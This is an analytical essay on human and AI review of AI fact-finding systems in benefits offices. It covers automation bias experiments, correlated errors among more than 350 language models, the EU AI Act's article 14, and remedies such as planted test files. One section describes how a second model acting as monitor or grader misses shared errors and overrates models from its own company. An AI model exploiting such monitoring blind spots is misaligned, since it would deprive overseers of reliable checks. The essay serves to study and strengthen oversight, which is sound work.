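Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. We cannot tell from the two scandals how common it is, because the reviewers lacked information that even a careful person would have needed. Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers can give people a wrong recommendation along with enough information to reject it.

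Walter (2023) cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and others in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations from an algorithm. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine by researchers in this field, reports an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

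Someone who has been given an explanation of how a system works in general may still not know that it is wrong in a particular case. The official in the benefits office could fully understand how the system ranks documents and still not know about the landlord's letter.

The same article gives examples of people who did catch mistakes. Child welfare workers corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice, operators took over self-driving cars that were heading into danger, and ordinary users noticed false statements by early versions of ChatGPT. In each case, the person had another source of information, such as professional experience, a view of the road or knowledge of the subject. That may be why they succeeded, though the examples are too different to prove it.

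A larger experiment tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some participants received advice from a system the researchers had programmed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from.

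Their approval was therefore no evidence that a system was fair. They may still have been able to recognise some bad recommendations. A discriminatory system also recommends many good applicants, and the average of 55% could include some sensible choices.

The figure is also too low to suggest simple automation bias, since the participants rejected the advice almost half the time. *Fair decision making* (2024), from the Commission's own EU Policy Lab, even says they largely ignored it. Both descriptions can be true, because someone who ignores advice will still often happen to agree with it.

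A human reviewer can make a good system's results worse by ignoring it when it is right. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but discrimination remained because participants still acted on their own preferences. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests before fairness. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

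A University of Washington experiment found that people do follow biased advice in some circumstances, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four were qualified, with equal credentials, and their names or memberships indicated their race. Participants chose once without any recommendation, then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations from an AI that the researchers simulated so that they could control its bias. The participants' choices came to reflect that bias.

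These participants could see the candidates' details for themselves, and the recommendation still influenced them. The candidates had equal credentials, so participants had no strong reason to prefer anyone, and following the recommendation was an easy way to choose. The European participants may have had firmer preferences, which would help explain why the advice influenced them less. If so, people are most likely to defer to a machine when the evidence seems evenly balanced, which is also when a reviewer's independent judgment would be most useful.

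The rates from these experiments may be a poor guide to how often officials would accept a false account of events. In hiring and lending, reviewers choose between applicants, so a reviewer who disagrees about one can pick another. A reviewer who doubts a fact-finder's account of what happened has to find out what is wrong with it, which takes more work.

### A second AI model as the reviewer

An agency could avoid relying on tired or hurried staff by using a second AI model to check the first. A model can read all 900 pages of the woman's file in the time an official needs to read a few. Whether this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

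Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this for more than 350 language models, the kind of AI that produces text. They used the models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public rankings. They could not simply count how often two models agreed, because two good models will agree on most questions by both being right. Instead, they took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

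| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more than random guessing would predict. One pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An agency that bought both models would have wrongly believed that it had two independent opinions.

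The true dependence between models is probably smaller than the gap between the last two columns. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would tend to share more errors than random guessing would produce. Any mistakes in the answer key would also raise the figures, because two models that were both right would appear to share an error.

A second model would miss less than 60% of the first model's errors if it correctly answered some of the questions that the first got wrong. Suppose it correctly answers half of them. It would notice those mistakes. On the other half it would repeat the first model's answer 60% of the time, so it would approve about 30% of the first model's errors. If both models guessed at random among the wrong answers, it would approve about 17%. The figure of one half is invented, but the example shows that a second model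 can be useful even when its errors overlap heavily with the first model's.

Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. On Helm, with accuracy held constant, two models from the same company shared only about two percentage points more of their errors than two from different companies. On HuggingFace the difference was nearly seven points, and a shared basic design added almost eight more. Accuracy had a larger effect. By the Helm estimates, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. For two models one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74%.

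Kim and colleagues report that Goel and others, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also concluded that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and others used a different measure, which corrects for accuracy and accounts for how confident a model is in each answer.

The models in these rankings date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more accurate, so a second model will have fewer errors to catch on such questions. But if the pattern has continued, it will also be worse at catching the ones that remain. An agency cannot avoid this problem by running the same model twice with different instructions. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which a model still wrote similar code after changes to the prompt or the randomness setting.

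They also tested what happens when one model marks another's answers. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In some cases it especially overrated models from its own company. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked a right answer as wrong whenever it could not have answered correctly itself. An agency that used an older, cheaper model to check a better one could therefore reject some true findings.

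Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about a fifth got none. Some of them were presumably a poor match whom good recruiters would also have rejected. But an applicant whom one model had misjudged could not count on the other 19 firms to correct the mistake.

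These tests all gave each model the same complete question. In the benefits office, a second model that received only the account and the 40 selected pages would miss the landlord's letter, however different it was from the first. If it received all 900 pages, it might find the letter, unless it also classed the letter as irrelevant. Only testing the two models together on cases with known answers can show how often both make the same mistake, and Kim and colleagues recommend such testing for any model that grades another. A benefits office has few such cases, because in most of its files the only finding on record is the one somebody approved.

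## What human review of an AI fact-finder would need

In the benefits example, the official who approves the system's account and the appeal body that hears the woman's objection could each save her from a debt she does not owe. Their position partly resembles that of the judges at Boulogne and Douai.

### Where the comparison with Outreau holds

Both reviewers read the system's account first, so they know its conclusion before they see any evidence, and then they see only the pages the system selected. The official has a queue of other accounts to approve. He cannot question the partner, just as the detention judges could not order separate confrontations. The woman probably has no lawyer, and she cannot complain that the system ignored a letter if she does not know the letter is in her file.

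Once Badaoui had heard a suspect's name, nobody could interview her as if she hadn't. But the office can run its system again on the same 900 pages, telling it to assume that the partner lived elsewhere and to look for evidence of that. If the second account is as convincing as the first, the reviewer knows that the file does not establish where the partner lived, though the same model may overlook the landlord's letter both times.

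The system can also log every page it opens, which is probably more useful to a reviewer than the system's own explanation of its conclusion. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one experiment, the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

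Reviewers also have no loyalty to a computer program, as they might to a colleague they work with and whose career they could damage. This may help less than expected, because their managers chose the system and every rejected account slows the queue. Rod Ismay's defence of Horizon shows that an organisation can protect a program as stubbornly as judges protect a colleague.

An AI fact-finder could produce thousands of accounts in the time Burgaud needed for one investigation, and that volume is a clear disadvantage. But a flaw that recurs in many accounts is easier to find than one investigator's isolated mistake, if somebody compares cases. The Dutch judges and the British criminal courts could not make such comparisons.

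### Remedies and their costs

The office should give reviewers the whole file, because a reviewer who sees only the 40 selected pages cannot discover what the system left out. Outreau shows that access alone is not enough, since the appeal chamber had access to the whole file and still sent everybody to trial. Reading everything also takes time. At 300 words a page, an average reader would need about 19 hours for 900 pages. A search tool would be much quicker, but it should be separate from the system under review, which might rank the landlord's letter last again. The Horizon cases suggest that reviewers also need the supplier's list of known faults.

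**Reviewers would need to record their own finding before seeing the AI's, to reduce deference to it.** The evidence for this is fairly encouraging. Green cites two studies in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Neither study involved long case files, which reviewers would have to read before forming a view. A quicker version would be for the official to spend ten minutes listing the documents that could show where the partner lived, such as a lease or records of rent payments, and then search for them before opening the AI's account. The appeal body should do the same before it learns that the official approved. Some reviewers will treat the list as a formality, and others may become too attached to their first impression.

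A reviewer needs the power to order new inquiries when the file is incomplete. The appeal chamber at Douai had this power but did not use it before sending the case to trial, and the hearing that parliament created in 2007 is also optional. The office could instead make an inquiry compulsory whenever a reviewer or the woman names a specific source that nobody has checked. I would also bar the office from collecting the debt until the inquiry is finished, because each delay in Outreau kept the suspects in prison longer. A pause in collection gives people who really owe money a reason to ask for pointless inquiries, so they should have to name a source.

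The office could fund an objector, an outside lawyer or caseworker paid to argue against the AI's account. Christian Godard got out of prison after his defence filed a detailed brief, and it took a mass civil action to obtain the Horizon documents. These cases show that reviewers can change their minds when somebody finds the contrary evidence, though not how often an objector would succeed. The office should assign the objector automatically, because people like Franck Lavier may never ask. If three hours of an objector's time cost €150, that is about 1% of a €14,000 debt but half of a €300 one, so the office would probably have to set a minimum debt for assigning an objector.

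**Case-specific reasons.** In Outreau, stock phrases and copied typing errors at least showed outsiders that the judges had not thought much about the individual prisoner. A language model can write fluent, specific reasons for almost any conclusion, so this warning sign would disappear if the model wrote the reasons. The reviewer should therefore write them himself, and whichever way he decides, he should name the best evidence against his decision and explain why it did not persuade him. Green mentions that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval only when staff override its child welfare algorithm. This discourages careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easier choice, as it was for the Utah judges who reviewed search warrants. Writing reasons in every case would take a few more minutes per case, and French experience suggests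 that reviewers will slip back into stock phrases unless somebody checks.

**Planted test cases.** The justice ministry could not say how often French judges had confirmed wrong detentions. The benefits office can measure its reviewers' mistakes by mixing invented files with known answers into the ordinary queue. Some of the accounts in these files should be wrong and others right, because the value of a confirmation depends on how often the reviewer confirms each kind. Gaudeul and colleagues did something similar with their deliberately discriminatory system. With 100 planted errors, a measured miss rate of 40% would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. The files take time to write, reviewers may learn to recognise them, and they test only for mistakes that somebody thought of planting.

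The office should judge its review process by the errors it detects rather than by its number of layers. To do this, it should send the same files, containing planted errors, through both reviews and count how many errors survive. If the official and the appeal body miss the same ones, the appeal adds nothing except cost. The test costs little to run once the files exist, but it may embarrass the agency by forcing it to admit that a layer it had advertised as a safeguard was useless.

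### The housing support case under both kinds of review

If the office reviews the case the way the French judges reviewed Outreau, the official checks a few quotations against the 40 pages, finds them accurate, and approves the account with a standard sentence. The woman writes back that her partner never lived with her, but she does not know what evidence would help. The appeal body reads the same 40 pages and sees that the official agreed with the system. It reasons that anyone facing a €14,000 debt would deny it, and confirms the decision. The office now has two human confirmations, which its managers may cite as proof that the system works.

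With the remedies in place, the case might go like this:

1. The official lists the documents that could show where the partner lived. He searches all 900 pages for them, and has a good chance of finding the landlord's letter.
2. If he misses it, the objector uses the log to look through the pages that the system opened but did not select.
3. The appeal body forms its own view of the evidence before it learns what the official decided. It then orders the office to ask the landlord for rent records, and collection stops while the office waits for them.
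4. If the records support the letter, the appeal body cancels the debt and explains which evidence changed the result.
5. The office checks whether the system ignored landlords' letters in other people's files, and adds a similar case to its tests.

The landlord's letter would not settle the matter, since the partner could have rented a room and still lived with the woman, but it would give somebody a reason to ask. If the letter had never reached the file, the search and the log would both be useless, and the question would come up only if the woman or her objector knew about the room.

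### What article 14 of the AI Act requires

European law will require some human oversight of such systems, but much less than this. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

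- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

So the official must be free to disagree, as the Outreau judges were. Article 14 does not itself require him to see the whole file or form a view first, nor does it set a minimum share of errors he must catch. It requires two competent people to check a result separately only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Even there, EU or national law can exempt police, migration and border authorities from the second check on the ground that it is disproportionate.

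The clause on automation bias requires only awareness, which is a weak protection. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also describes responsibility as divided asymmetrically between suppliers and the organisations that use their systems. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but only the office decides whether an official must approve ten accounts a day or a hundred. Organisations that use high-risk systems must make sure that the people overseeing them are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, but even competent officials need time to check each account.

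None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a week before that, a new European Union regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and the courts, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date does not depend on when the standards appear, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use by 2 December 2027 normally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installed its system in November 2027 and did not change the design would therefore not have to meet article 14 until August 2030, more than two and a half years later.

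Article 14 will not apply to some fact-finding tools. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a list of examples, classes a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a person then investigates. The system in the housing example should count as high-risk too, because it helps the office decide whether to reclaim money. But the list exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption assumes careful human review, which article 14 is meant to make possible.

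The European Commission makes a similar distinction for courts. It treats a system that analyses the facts and drafts a judgment as high-risk, but not one that builds a chronology from the evidence or one that transcribes hearings, even if mistakes in the transcript could affect people's rights. Outreau suggests that this is too lenient, because some of the most serious disputes in that case were about what Burgaud had left out of his interview records. The Commission does say, in another court example, that the functions of a system must be assessed together, so an agency could not easily avoid the rules by presenting page selection and drafting as separate modules.

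Another exemption covers a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft does not address. This exemption is easier to defend because the judge has already reached a view, so the tool is more likely to expose gaps in his reasoning than to replace it. These classifications may still change, since the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) was a consultation text.

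### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make bad systems look safe enough to use and give agencies somebody to blame when those systems fail.

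Green's best legal example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness, but was reassured that judges could overrule it. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that must not change any sentence is pointless, and that if the court did not trust the program, it should have examined it more closely.

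On blame, he describes a Black man whom Detroit police arrested because of a wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers' sloppy work. The officers had been careless, but they had not chosen to buy the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would keep the human reviewer, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments would test ordinary volunteers first, then the staff who would use the algorithm. A public or democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule requiring city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

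One reply is that oversight rules can be made testable. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the AI Act, considers methods from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Testing answers Green's first objection only if regulators choose the experiments. A checklist would record that the official had training and an override button, which would give the false reassurance he warns about.

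Green's evidence is also less decisive for an AI fact-finder than for the systems he studied, because most of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge has no document to check such a prediction against, whereas an official can compare a claim about a bank statement with the statement. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His article dates from 2022, so it does not cover people who check long accounts by recent language models, which may be harder to doubt because they are fluent.

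He argues more convincingly that even perfect oversight would not make an unjust system acceptable. If the Dutch tax authority had established every parent's childcare costs correctly, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families. Better fact-finding might even have made the rule harder to challenge.

A weakness of his own proposal is that the council or the public would judge the system from a report written by the agency that wants to use it. Unless they can commission their own tests, they would depend on that agency's account, as the reviewers in Outreau depended on the first fact-finder's.

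### When overrides make decisions worse

A conscientious reviewer can also increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of these but also rejects 4% of the correct ones. He lets 25 errors through and adds 38 of his own, which makes 63 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if he had approved everything.

Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode a program's advice to release defendants, which increased detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He adds that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

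Some regulators have made the problem worse by suggesting that a reviewer who nearly always agrees is not really deciding. An official could satisfy them by rejecting accounts at random, without protecting anyone.

A better rule would be to send a rejected account back for further inquiry instead of reversing the decision. In the example, the office would then spend some time rechecking the 38 correct accounts, and would presumably confirm most of them. The rule would not suit cases where the person is in prison, as in Outreau. There, a reviewer with serious doubts should release the person first and order the inquiry afterwards.

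### Whether careful review removes the savings

If an official had to read all 900 pages in every case, having a machine read them first would save nothing. Reading 10,000 such cases a year would take about 190,000 hours, and an agency that bought the system to cut costs will not pay for that.

The office can still learn a lot from a sample. If a flaw affects 2% of cases, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, whether the office handles 10,000 cases or 100,000. Reading 150 files in full would take about 2,850 hours, equivalent to 17 minutes for each of 10,000 cases. Sampling works because the same system writes every account, so a mistake in one file is a reason to search the others. However, the reader still has to recognise the mistake, and a sample is poor at finding rare ones. A flaw that harmed only ten people in 10,000 would have about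 a 14% chance of appearing in a sample of 150.

Sampling also does little for a person whose file nobody picks. The office would still need to pay for objectors and new inquiries in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, and the woman's €14,000 debt should be one of them. It would still save some money, since most accounts would need only a short review. If an agency cannot afford this, it should not use the system to decide what people owe.
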